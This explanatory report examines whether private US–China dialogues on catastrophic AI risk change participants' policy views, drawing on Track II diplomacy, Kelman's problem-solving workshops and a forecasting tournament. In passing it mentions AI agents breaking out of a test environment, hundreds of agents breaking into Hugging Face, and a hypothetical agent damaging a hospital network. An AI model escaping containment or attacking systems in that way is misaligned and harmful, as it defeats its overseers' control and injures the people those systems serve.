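# Do private dialogues on catastrophic AI risk change participants' later policy positions?

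## What these dialogues are and what counts as a changed position

Private dialogues on catastrophic AI risk are closed meetings at which researchers, company staff, former officials and policy scholars from different countries discuss how advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale. The harms they discuss include terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, AI systems carrying out cyberattacks, and developers losing control of their AI systems. Many of the meetings bring together American and Chinese participants, because the two countries lead in building the most capable systems and their governments have seldom discussed the dangers with each other. The organisers hope the meetings will eventually lead to safer policy, but it is unclear whether participants change their views, or whether changed views lead them to support different policies.

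### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part, and Track I means talks between governments. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) that the American side complained of Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese side of American "restrictions and pressure". The governments did not formally discuss AI risk again for two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. After a summit in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to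 VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Track II means talks among people who represent no government. Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. TRANSCEND's *Shadow Boxing or Filling an Empty Diplomatic Space?* quotes his definition of it as unofficial, informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations, intended to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise people and resources in ways that might help resolve the conflict.

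Track 1.5 dialogues bring together private experts and officials who take part unofficially. The China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, for example, began in 2023 and held its third round in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks among the attendees, and the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, on the American side.

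In practice the line between Track 1.5 and Track II is unclear. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has funded several of these dialogues. Its researcher Christian Ruhl writes in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that he generally finds the label "Track 1.5" unhelpful. He argues that participants in many nominally private talks have close ties to their governments, and that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) note in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, that people at a Track II meeting speak in a personal capacity, but expect closer government links to limit what Chinese participants can say. This makes it harder to detect a change of mind. If a Chinese professor sounds warmer about incident reporting in the third round than in the first, the professor's own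 view may have changed, or the professor may be reflecting a change in the ministry's position.

### Who attends, who pays and who hears about it

Concordia AI built a database of dialogues on AI between China and the West. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported that most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Three weeks later, Xu and Sun (2024) made the same complaint in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* and warned that the talks could dwell on geopolitics and neglect technical safety. They list Concordia AI's analysis among their resources, so they probably did not count participants independently.

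Companies have their own reason to stay away, since an AI developer may fear that its employees will reveal what it has achieved internally (Guest and Williams, 2024, *Topics for track IIs*). Some company staff have still taken part, for example in private talks in Geneva in 2023.

Private foundations provide much of the funding for these dialogues. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li argues that the talks survived Washington's turn away from AI safety partly because foundations funded them, so there was no government budget to cut. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 per session. It defends paying for good hotels, business-class flights and subsidised drinks because Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and talk more freely in side conversations. Guest and colleagues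 advise organisers to find non-partisan money, so that neither side suspects the meeting of serving the other. Funders and organisers have also written much of the literature on whether the talks work, and Ruhl himself concedes that self-promotion makes some claims of past success hard to evaluate.

Most organisers rely on some version of the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which met in July 2026, follows it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers also consider withholding some or all of the guests' names. To offset the secrecy, they recommend publishing a short summary afterwards, called a readout, if the participants agree.

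The dialogues are kept secret from the public much more than from governments. Organisers told Ruhl that both sides expect participants to brief their own officials, and one participant in US–China talks on AI and biology told a reporter he was sure that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. He did not mind, because he wanted the information to spread. So intelligence services may know a good deal about what a delegate said in a session that researchers studying the delegate's views know nothing about.

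### The main series

The number of dialogues depends on which kinds are included. In May 2024 Concordia AI found eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two of them focused on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") systems. The United States and China alone had more than 40 dialogues on all subjects. In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research centre GovAI, gave a figure of twelve in the newsletter ChinaTalk and attributed it to Concordia AI. Kimmel neither named the twelve nor dated the count, and the wording leaves it unclear whether all of them deal with safety. The number of series has probably grown, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of dialogue.

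The longest-running series is the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety gather leading computer scientists and publish joint statements. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes these dialogues, also sent researchers to Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

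Other series are narrower or cover AI among many other topics. INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and CACDA, a Chinese arms-control association, have run talks that included a session on AI and biological risk, for which Founders Pledge gave €115,000. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, runs a broad dialogue on economics that includes AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that has sponsored exchanges since 1972, holds an annual dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round took place in October 2025.

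### Exchanging perceptions and drafting recommendations

KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a news report from September 2026, describes two different aims of Track II: building understanding and working toward policy recommendations that both sides can accept.

Exchanging perceptions means meeting to learn how the other side sees a problem, with no joint text expected. Waging Nonviolence's *Track II Diplomacy* (2024) treats this as the minimum aim of any such talks. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who attended several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people speak more candidly when they feel no need to reach a public consensus. Such a meeting can succeed without changing anyone's policy if participants come to understand the opposing policy better, or if the visitors learn that the other side is more hostile than they had hoped.

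Drafting recommendations means meeting to agree on a text on what governments or companies should do. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' digital economy talks of October 2025 were off the record, but they produced a public text with a list of delegates, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The text doesn't show which delegates gave way on which sentences.

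A single dialogue series may start with exchanging information and later move to joint problem-solving. Ruhl reports that joint problem-solving may be impossible in the early stages, when exchanging information takes up most of the time. He gives this as one reason to fund several years of meetings at once. Another is that repeated exchanges among the same people build trust.

An older way of classifying these talks comes from the Middle East. Hussein Agha, Shai Feldman, Ahmad Khalidi and Zeev Schiff, two Palestinians and two Israelis who had taken part in unofficial talks, wrote *Track-II Diplomacy* (2003) about contacts between Israelis and their neighbours. They called talks "soft" if they aimed to familiarise participants with each other and each other's views, and "hard" if they aimed to help start negotiations on political agreements between governments. A review in Middle East Quarterly,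 *Track-II Diplomacy* (2004), describes this distinction and the book's judgement that the participants' relationship with their national leaders is the "most crucial and decisive element".

Soft talks and the exchange of perceptions are nearly the same thing. Hard talks and drafting overlap less, because "hard" describes how close a meeting is to an official negotiation and "drafting" describes what the meeting produces. Scientists who publish a joint statement with no negotiation in prospect are drafting, but their talks are not especially hard by the 2003 definition. Talks can also be hard without drafting. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told the KPBS reporter how officials tried to revive military talks that China had cut off in 2022. In Track II dialogues, they floated ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, then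 took those ideas into formal channels and negotiated there. That was hard Track II, and her account mentions no joint text.

### Four things that can change

Whichever job a meeting is meant to do, "it changed people's minds" can refer to any of four things:

- a belief about risk, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is;
- a belief about what the other side thinks, fears or would do;
- a stated policy preference, meaning what the person says governments or companies should do;
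- an act, such as a signature, advice to a minister or the adoption of a rule.

A policy position here means what a person or organisation publicly supports, signs, advises or enacts, so it includes stated preferences and acts. The two kinds of belief are private, and a person can hold them for years without any outward sign.

A hypothetical participant, a former American arms-control official now at a think tank, flies to Singapore for three days of talks with Chinese experts. Beforehand she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 2 per cent. She thinks her Chinese counterparts raise safety mainly to get American chip export controls loosened. She opposes an emergency channel for AI incidents, and she has never signed a statement on the subject.

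A technical briefing about AI agents that broke out of a test environment might raise her estimate of the risk from 2 per cent to 10 without changing her position on the channel. If she still distrusts her counterparts, the higher estimate could make her keener for the United States to keep its lead, and she would still oppose the channel.

Or the briefing does not persuade her, but over dinner two Chinese scientists convince her that their worry is sincere. Her estimate of the risk stays at 2 per cent. She still opposes the channel, because the scientists, however sincere, do not decide whether Beijing answers a call. She would have in mind the spy-balloon incident of 2023, when, Kimmel recalls, the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call on a line meant for such crises. The dinner could instead have made her more suspicious, since, as Ruhl says, dialogues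 can raise or lower trust.

Her policy preference can also change by itself. Suppose a colleague shows her a design for the channel with a narrow trigger and no disclosure of how either side's models work. She now favours the channel because this design requires little and is safe, though her views of the danger and of Beijing haven't changed. A survey that asked only about risk and trust would miss this change in her view of feasibility.

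Then on the last afternoon the hosts circulate a statement in favour of responsible communication about AI. She signs it because the wording commits her to very little and refusing would embarrass people she likes. Her signature is easier for an outsider to find than anything else that happened in Singapore, but in this version it reflects no belief or preference. She could equally have come home with new beliefs and a new preference and done nothing, because her employer forbids signatures or because nobody in the administration asks for her advice. Some participants told the KPBS reporter that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than its predecessors did.

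Brookings (2026) says its dialogue with Tsinghua explores emerging issues before governments have fully developed their positions. Some participants will also arrive with no view on, say, how to verify a limit on AI training. Forming a first opinion is a real effect of a meeting, but it differs from giving up an old one and is probably easier to bring about.

### Why the change is hard to measure

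None of the organisers described above appears to have published a survey of participants' views before and after a meeting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 72 per cent of a dialogue's American participants favour an incident channel afterwards, against 47 per cent of similar experts who did not attend. The 25-point gap looks like an effect. But if earlier surveys had found 65 per cent and 40 per cent, both groups rose by 7 points, and the estimated effect of the meeting is (72 − 65) − (47 − 40) = 0. The calculation needs all four numbers. Comparing participants only with their own earlier views would wrongly attribute 7 points to the meeting, and comparing them only with the experts who did not attend would wrongly attribute 25. Outside events can shift both groups at once. In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident VOA mentions, and two presidential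 summits put AI on the agenda.

Kimmel's poll found a gap between two groups of experts but had no baseline. One group had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was involved in current Track II work on AI safety. Both groups rated twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. They broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former official negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, nuclear risk and the use of new models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

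Years of Track II dialogue may have taught the participants that agreement is possible, or optimists may be more likely to join Track II. The former negotiators may also have once been just as hopeful and lost that hope during official talks, in which case the poll reflects a change in them rather than in the Track II participants. A single round of answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

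Organisers make the selection problem worse. Guest and colleagues advise them to invite people who will engage constructively, for instance because they are keen to work with others on AI safety. This makes sense for running a meeting, but it means participants tend to lean towards cooperation already. Organisers also look for guests with access to leaders, which Agha and colleagues thought decisive, but such guests would have some influence on policy whether or not they attended. In principle, an organiser with more suitable candidates than seats could choose among them by lottery and survey both those invited and those not, but this would be hard for a dialogue that depends on particular eminent people attending.

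The same problem arises with governments. A reader's forum summary of Rani Martin's study of Track II diplomacy lists the obstacles: the dialogues are infrequent, nobody can run anything like a randomised trial on them, and many of the factors that make talks feasible also affect the outcome of the conflict. For example, a thaw between Washington and Beijing makes a dialogue easier to hold and a cooperative policy more likely, so the two can occur together even if the dialogue changed nobody's mind.

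## Why changing participants and influencing policy can require different meetings

Participants who change their minds in a private dialogue affect policy only if they take their new views home and somebody with power listens. Organisers of private talks between hostile groups have worked on both steps since the 1960s, when John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat, began bringing influential people from opposing sides to University College London for confidential discussions guided by social scientists. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, sat on Burton's panel for a 1966 meeting on Cyprus and over the next four decades helped run some 80 workshops and related events, mostly with Israelis and Palestinians. He concluded that a meeting well suited to changing its participants is often badly suited to changing policy. Organisers of AI dialogues have the same problem, and Guest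 and colleagues borrow some of Kelman's methods in their 2023 guide.

### How a problem-solving workshop works

*The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) describes unofficial, direct communication between members of conflicting national groups, with social scientists in charge of the setting and the rules. Kelman and Cohen had organised their first workshop, with Israelis and Palestinians, in 1971. Kelman described a typical workshop in detail in two articles from 2010.

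The workshops bring together three to six people from each side and two to four facilitators, whom Kelman calls the third party. Participants have included members of parliament, former ministers, journalists, and academics who write for newspapers or are likely to return to advisory posts. Serving officials rarely attend. Kelman looks for people near the political centre of their own society who are interested in a negotiated settlement and willing to sit with the other side as equals. This excludes committed opponents of any settlement, so the workshops can't show whether talking would change their minds.

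Each side first meets separately with the facilitators for four to five hours. Then everyone meets together for about two and a half days, often over a weekend at a university. Kelman likes universities because people can treat a discussion there as "just academic". This makes it safer to drop the hostility that their own communities expect of them.

The facilitators enforce seven ground rules. The first amounts to the Chatham House Rule, and it binds the facilitators too. Participants address each other and not their audiences at home, analyse the conflict without scoring points, and treat it as a shared problem. No one expects an agreement. The weaker side has the same right to be heard as the stronger one. The facilitators don't take positions or propose solutions. Kelman allowed no audience and no record, and he refused to tape the sessions even for research. This privacy made it easier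 for participants to be candid, but without a record nobody can check whose views changed.

The facilitators can still comment on content, for example by summarising a point or noting where the sides differ, and on process, when an exchange in the room resembles the conflict outside. They occasionally offer a concept from research. Guest and colleagues describe a process comment by Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of unofficial talks. Two groups were deadlocked because each thought the other had to move first. Jones pointed out that each group saw its own side's politics as messy and the other side's as orderly, and the deadlock broke.

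The discussion follows a fixed order. The sides first exchange information about the situation and the mood at home. Each side then explains the needs and fears that any solution would have to address, and the other side summarises what it heard so the speakers can correct it. They look for solutions that would satisfy both sides only after this step. In a workshop on an AI incident channel, for instance, the Americans might have to restate a Chinese fear that incident reports would expose weaknesses in Chinese systems before anyone proposed what a report should contain. Participants discuss political obstacles fourth, because Kelman thinks discussing them earlier would stifle new ideas. If time allows, they finish by looking for steps that they, their organisations or their governments could take to get around the obstacles.

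Kelman counts a workshop as successful if participants leave with a better understanding of the other side's perspective, their own priorities and how the conflict sustains itself, even if they have not outlined a settlement. These are mostly changes in belief about the other side. Kelman (1998) writes in *Interactive Problem Solving* that the ultimate goal is still to bring these insights into political debate and official decisions. He relies on the participants to do that when they return to their parties, newspapers and universities.

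Good evidence for even the first step, changing participants, is scarce. Nadim Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, found only anecdotes that workshops change participants in the intended way. He ran workshops with Kelman for years, so he had no reason to be unfair to the method. He also warned against assuming that any contact between adversaries is better than none. Social psychologists have found that contact improves attitudes only under strict conditions, such as equal status and support from both sides' institutions. Kelman's equality rule provides equal status inside the room, but an organiser has much less control over whether the institutions at home approve.

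### Closeness to power

Kelman and Cohen suggested that the conditions that help workshop participants change their views may conflict with those that help them carry the changes into policy. By 2010 Kelman was writing that the two sets of requirements are often contradictory, and his best example was the choice of participants. A serving official could apply the lessons of a workshop immediately, but has a government position to defend and so is less likely to learn anything. Someone far from government can explore hypothetical ideas but may know nobody who could act on them. Kelman's compromise was to invite people who hold no office but have influence over those who do.

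Suppose, with invented numbers, that the organiser of a US–China dialogue on AI can fill the American seats with either government advisers or independent scholars. Only 10 per cent of the advisers change their minds, but those who do can influence policy at home 50 per cent of the time. Among the scholars, 40 per cent change their minds, but those who do can influence policy only 10 per cent of the time. So 5 per cent of the advisers would both change their minds and influence policy, compared with 4 per cent of the scholars.

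Advisers: 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

Scholars: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

For every 100 guests, the advisers produce five cases of transfer and the scholars four. A questionnaire on the last afternoon would record ten changed minds among the advisers and 40 among the scholars, so an organiser who relied on it would invite the scholars, even though they produce fewer cases of transfer. If 15 per cent of the scholars who changed their minds went on to influence policy, rather than 10 per cent, the scholars would produce six cases, more than the advisers. Kelman's middle group would produce 6.25 cases if 25 per cent changed their minds and 25 per cent of those had influence, but only four if both rates were 20 per cent.

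The calculation also counts all changes equally, though an adviser may have shifted on a detail, such as which office should answer an emergency call, while a scholar has reconsidered whether cooperation is possible at all. Without before-and-after surveys, nobody can state either rate for AI dialogues.

In US–China talks, the Chinese participants usually have closer links to their government than the Americans do. An organiser who invites professors from both countries may therefore get Americans who are free to change their positions but have little influence, and Chinese participants who have influence but less freedom to change. Guest and colleagues want participants who are well connected to the groups the dialogue should influence and also ready to look beyond official positions. Such people exist but are probably hard to find.

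Participants' need for permission also makes it harder to choose whom to invite. Most of the Palestinians in Kelman's early workshops wanted the Palestine Liberation Organization to know that they weren't presenting themselves as rival negotiators. Kelman met its chairman, Yasser Arafat, in 1980, partly because he hoped Arafat would approve when people asked about attending. Such permission makes it easier for ideas from the meeting to influence policy, since the leadership already knows about it, but participants who need permission are probably less free to abandon the leadership's view.

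Chataway (2002), in *The Problem of Transfer from Confidential Interactive Problem‐Solving*, suggests a way to ease the tension between changing participants and influencing policy without changing who attends. Chataway observes that facilitators had mostly left it to participants to generate and transfer new ideas. Chataway argues that facilitators also learn from a workshop and can pass on its ideas, and that each group's strengths offset the other's weaknesses. For example, a facilitator with no side in the conflict can publish an idea that would get a participant into trouble, while a participant has standing at home that an outsider lacks. Chataway thinks this division of labour creates more opportunities for transfer while keeping the process confidential.

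Kelman accepted the point and had acted on it himself. He wrote articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that drew on what he had observed in workshops, and in June 2010 one of his groups asked the facilitators to take its ideas to American officials. Some practitioners doubt that facilitators should write or speak about the substance of a conflict. Kelman replied that, to his knowledge, participants had never objected to this, perhaps because he tried to be even-handed.

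Staff at Brookings and Concordia AI are in a similar position, since they convene AI dialogues and also write about AI policy. If one of their recommendations reaches a government after a dialogue, it may have come from the participants, or the organisers may have already held that view before the dialogue.

### Secrecy, wording, repetition and agenda

People speculate more freely when nobody can quote them, so secrecy helps them change their minds. But secrecy also makes it harder for their new ideas to influence policy, because an official who hears one wants to know who on the other side supports it. Rouhana describes a partial solution, in which a participant tells colleagues at home that people on the other side found an idea acceptable, without naming them. He thinks this gives the idea authority, though the colleagues have to take the claim on trust. In the workshop that he and Kelman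 ran in the early 1990s, participants were also responsible for getting political clearance and reporting to their own policymakers. The content stayed private, but the leaderships knew about the meetings.

Companies run into the same difficulty when they take managers away for a few days to rethink strategy. MacIntosh, MacLean and Seidl report an argument by other management scholars that these workshops feel effective because they are separated from ordinary structures, and that the same separation "may hinder the transfer of ideas". The transfer is harder for an employee of an AI company who comes back from a dialogue abroad, because their colleagues weren't there and the rules may forbid saying who was.

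Drafting a text also takes time from other discussion. In a meeting of two and a half days, an afternoon spent on whether governments "should" or "could" share incident reports leaves less time to find out why the other side fears sharing them. Drafting brings back the outside audience too, since people who will have to defend a sentence in Washington or Beijing start choosing words for readers there. Kelman's rule against expecting agreement was meant to prevent this, and he suspended it for a working group that set out in 1994 to publish joint papers.

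A text can reach officials who never meet its writers. Drafting one can also expose disagreements that people leave unspoken in polite conversation. Rouhana thinks that discussing particular issues shows more precisely where agreement ends, and that official negotiators could use the result. One of Kelman's later groups tried to serve both purposes in one series of meetings. It spent its first meetings, from 2004, on trust between the two societies and was moving towards a joint paper by 2006. The members then decided that political events had made the paper untimely and went back to open discussion.

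Whether to invite the same people again depends on whether changing participants or influencing policy matters more. Ten American and ten Chinese participants make 100 cross-border pairs. Over three meetings, an organiser can bring the same 100 pairs together three times or 300 different pairs together once each. Guest and colleagues expect repetition to build stronger relationships and familiarity with the rules, and turnover to create more relationships. They leave the choice to the organiser. Repetition gives each participant more chance to change, while turnover involves 60 people, who can carry ideas into more institutions than 20 can.

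Kelman also saw a difficulty in how closely group members should bond. They need some closeness to think together, but a group that becomes too close may stop testing its ideas against opinion at home, and colleagues there may start to see its members as belonging to the group instead of to them.

Progress is easier when experts discuss specific technical problems. Kelman and Cohen considered the advantages of focusing on specific functional problems, and Guest and colleagues observe that technical questions more often have right answers that people can work towards together. They cite Jones's suggestion that a few Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where the wider group is stuck, because they share experience the others lack.

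Policy may depend on questions that technical specialists leave out. American and Chinese computer scientists could agree on how to test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon and still be unable to tell a minister what happens if only one country runs the test. If the organiser invites officials and strategists to answer that question, the conversation moves towards national positions, and the participants are less likely to change their minds.

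### The return home

Transfer can also fail after a good meeting because participants may lose credibility at home or return to their old views, which is known as the re-entry problem. According to Rouhana, transfer requires participants to learn something, retain it when they get home, and use it in what they say and do.

An organiser of two long-running groups of influential Israelis and Palestinians noticed signs at every meeting that participants could not always apply earlier insights to new events, particularly when relations outside were bad. They often had to relearn some of what they had learned. He offers these as observations, without measurements. A plausible explanation is that participants could hear the other side's view of an event at the workshop, while at home their colleagues all accept the same explanation of each new incident.

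Suppose an American arms-control official returns from a private dialogue in Singapore in favour of an emergency channel for AI incidents. A month later, an AI agent running on Chinese servers damages an American hospital network, and the Chinese government says nothing for four days. If she were still in Singapore, a Chinese participant might tell her that the ministry was still trying to find out which company ran the agent. In Washington, everyone around her takes the silence as proof of bad faith, and she may soon agree with them.

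Even a participant who keeps the new view may not argue for it at home. Rouhana writes that some people keep quiet for fear that others will accuse them of siding with the enemy or push them to the margins of their own community. Others will speak, but qualify the idea so heavily to make it acceptable that little of it is left. Guest and colleagues see a similar danger in US–China dialogues on AI. Outsiders may think that participants are dealing improperly with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without authority. Either suspicion could reduce the influence of participants who were already arguing for AI safety.

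Organisers have proposed several ways to ease participants' re-entry into their home communities. In *Searching for Common Ground*, Kaufman uses the final phase of a workshop to prepare participants for re-entry, and has them take some of the first follow-up steps while they are still together. Kelman also prepares participants by having them discuss political obstacles, including who will resist the idea and why, before they go home. Further meetings with the same people let them relearn what they have lost. Choosing people from the political mainstream also helps, because their communities are less likely to dismiss them as already friendly to the other side.

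Guest and colleagues suggest protecting participants' reputations by withholding names and inviting people from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like private dealing between two rivals. Organisers can also include guests with harsher views of the other country. A hawk who comes home in favour of an incident channel would be more persuasive than a dove, but hawks are probably also less likely to change their views.

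The invented scholars illustrate how better re-entry might help. Their 10 per cent chance of carrying a change home could consist of a 50 per cent chance of keeping it and a 20 per cent chance of using it (0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10). If follow-up meetings raised the chance of keeping it to 80 per cent, their overall rate would rise from 4 per cent to 6.4 per cent (0.40 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.064). That would put them ahead of the advisers, provided the same support did not help the advisers too. This gain would not require more converts, which suggests that an organiser might achieve more by spending some of the money for a bigger meeting on the months afterwards.

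### What the 2023 guidance advises for AI

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published the guidance by Guest and colleagues on 31 October 2023. The guidance is meant for a Track II dialogue among participants from American and Chinese institutions, and possibly others. The participants, most of them with technical training, would discuss catastrophes that could follow if advanced AI systems acted against their developers' intentions.

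Guest and colleagues want participants to approach the dialogue as a joint search for the truth rather than a negotiation. They expect this to lead to more accurate beliefs about the risks and better working relationships after the meeting. Facilitators can encourage it by restating a view before answering it, by having participants name shared goals at the start, and by including technical discussions. This advice is mainly for changing participants. It is close to Kelman's ground rules, and the three kinds of facilitator comment that Guest and colleagues recommend come originally from Kelman and Cohen.

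They rely mostly on participants' private conversations with their own organisations to carry ideas from the dialogue into policy. They think the Chatham House Rule encourages candour and may also help a good proposal escape controversy if nobody knows who made it. The readout they recommend could make it widely known that experts in both countries are worried, which might matter if each side is holding back safety measures because it expects the other to do nothing. It could also name policies the participants support.

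Confidentiality is hard to combine with a readout. A readout without names attracts less attention, which is a reason to publish at least some of them. Agreeing on the wording also means the participants are negotiating again. An organiser could reduce the problem by writing the readout alone and limiting it to the topics discussed, but governments would learn very little from it.

Guest and colleagues describe an older meeting that was more open. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, the main organiser, invited journalists, and he thought their presence protected the conference from looking like a secret gathering that imposed its conclusions on others. American health authorities later adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. Guest and colleagues still think confidentiality is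 usually better for the dialogues they have in mind, but they advise organisers to consider Berg's approach where public legitimacy is especially important.

The most serious warning from Guest and colleagues is that a dialogue could make the danger worse. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe usually includes the claim that it will be extremely powerful. A participant may accept that claim, pay less attention to the danger, and go home wanting their own side to build such systems sooner. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen others react to talk of large-scale AI risk partly in this way, at least temporarily, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

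In the invented example, 5 per cent of the advisers both changed their minds and argued for their new views at home. If one in four of them had changed in the wrong direction, 3.75 per cent would be arguing for more caution and 1.25 per cent for more speed. The net effect would be 2.5 per cent, half of what it would be if all of them had moved toward caution. It would be smaller still if governments listen more readily to people who want to win a race.

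To reduce this risk, Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to keep the discussion on safety and spend little time on military uses of AI, which encourage people to think about rivalry. That probably makes for a better conversation, but it largely leaves out the subject many officials care about most, so participants may return with little that interests a defence ministry. Technical discussion makes cooperation easier, but it could also spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues suggest rules against sharing technical details and a preference for conceptual questions.

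Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance rests on analogy and experience, not on measured outcomes. They drew on three sets of comparable meetings: Asilomar, the Pugwash conferences at which scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They took other recommendations from handbooks by experienced organisers, who were mainly concerned with violent conflict, often between groups within one country. The rest came from Guest and colleagues' own reasoning, and they acknowledge limited experience of AI safety dialogues. The advice may well be good, but they had no data on whether participants in a truth-seeking dialogue change more than participants in a negotiation, or on whether a readout helps or harms transfer.

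### Influence without converting anyone

Kelman's theory starts with a change in people on opposite sides. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the political scientists Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler developed a different account, in which nobody needs to convert an opponent. It centres on "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and what governments should try to achieve. A government that faces an unfamiliar technical problem doesn't know what its interests are, so it asks experts. If experts in several countries belong to the same network, their governments receive similar advice and may adopt compatible policies while still distrusting each other.

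Haas studied pollution in the Mediterranean, where scientists gained influence inside their own governments and national policies then converged. Adler applied the idea of epistemic communities to nuclear arms control. American strategists had worked out the main concepts of arms control before the superpowers negotiated missile limits. Guest and colleagues briefly mention epistemic communities as a reason for hope about AI dialogues.

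In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a study of unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye (2005) takes a position between the two theories. She thinks that much of the literature overstates what such talks achieve and pays too much attention to whether participants learn to see the enemy as human. A participant can keep a low opinion of an adversary and still decide that cooperation is worthwhile. Kaye gives the example of France, which began to cooperate with Germany after the Second World War because the French thought it was in their national interest. Warmer feelings came only after decades of working together. She argues that participants in unofficial talks take ideas from outside the region, adapt them to local conditions and pass them on to officials.

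If Haas and Adler are right, the organiser of an AI dialogue should make different choices. The organiser could invite experts who already agree on most of the problem and give them a technical agenda. Drafting a shared text would be worthwhile because it keeps the advice consistent in Washington and Beijing. Re-entry would be easier for participants whose views had not changed. Even if the dialogue succeeded, a survey of beliefs before and after the meeting would find almost no change. A researcher would have to look for the idea among officials and find out whether they got it from the network or already had it.

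The expert-network account works best where experts agree, so it applies less well to AI, where researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A dialogue among worried researchers can produce a shared view, but an official who dislikes that view can easily find qualified people who reject it. Governments also choose which experts to consult. A minister who already wants an incident channel may appoint scientists who favour one, and their advice would then look like the source of the policy.

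The experts also have to reach officials. Kaye found that neither the Middle East nor South Asia had formal channels for briefing officials on unofficial talks, so participants relied on personal contacts and published articles, and occasionally took government jobs themselves. In the invented example, if the scholars had already agreed with the idea, all 100 could carry it home, rather than only the 40 who changed their minds. At a 10 per cent success rate, that gives ten cases of transfer instead of four. Some of those ten scholars would have given their government the same advice without attending, so their cases don't count as effects of the dialogue.

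## Structured debates that measured beliefs before and after

Forecasting researchers, unlike the organisers of AI dialogues, have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, had them argue with people who disagreed, and then asked again. The participants spoke for no government and had nothing to negotiate, so these debates differ a good deal from a closed meeting between Americans and Chinese. But if a dialogue is supposed to work by changing minds about risk, the debates are a fair test of how far argument alone can do that.

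### A tournament that paid people to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a few months or years away. Over four stages, participants made forecasts and wrote arguments meant to improve other people's forecasts.

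A forecasting tournament cannot reward participants for correctly predicting human extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the organisers instead paid for arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of smaller events that could lead to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct predictions of other people's forecasts.

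AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart even with money offered for persuasion. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent for the experts and 2.13 per cent for the superforecasters.

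Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most of the others, thought the format made participants cover too many questions. The persuasion stages included 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to debate a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a mystery how an AI could understand causality until McCluskey suggested some reading. Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them.

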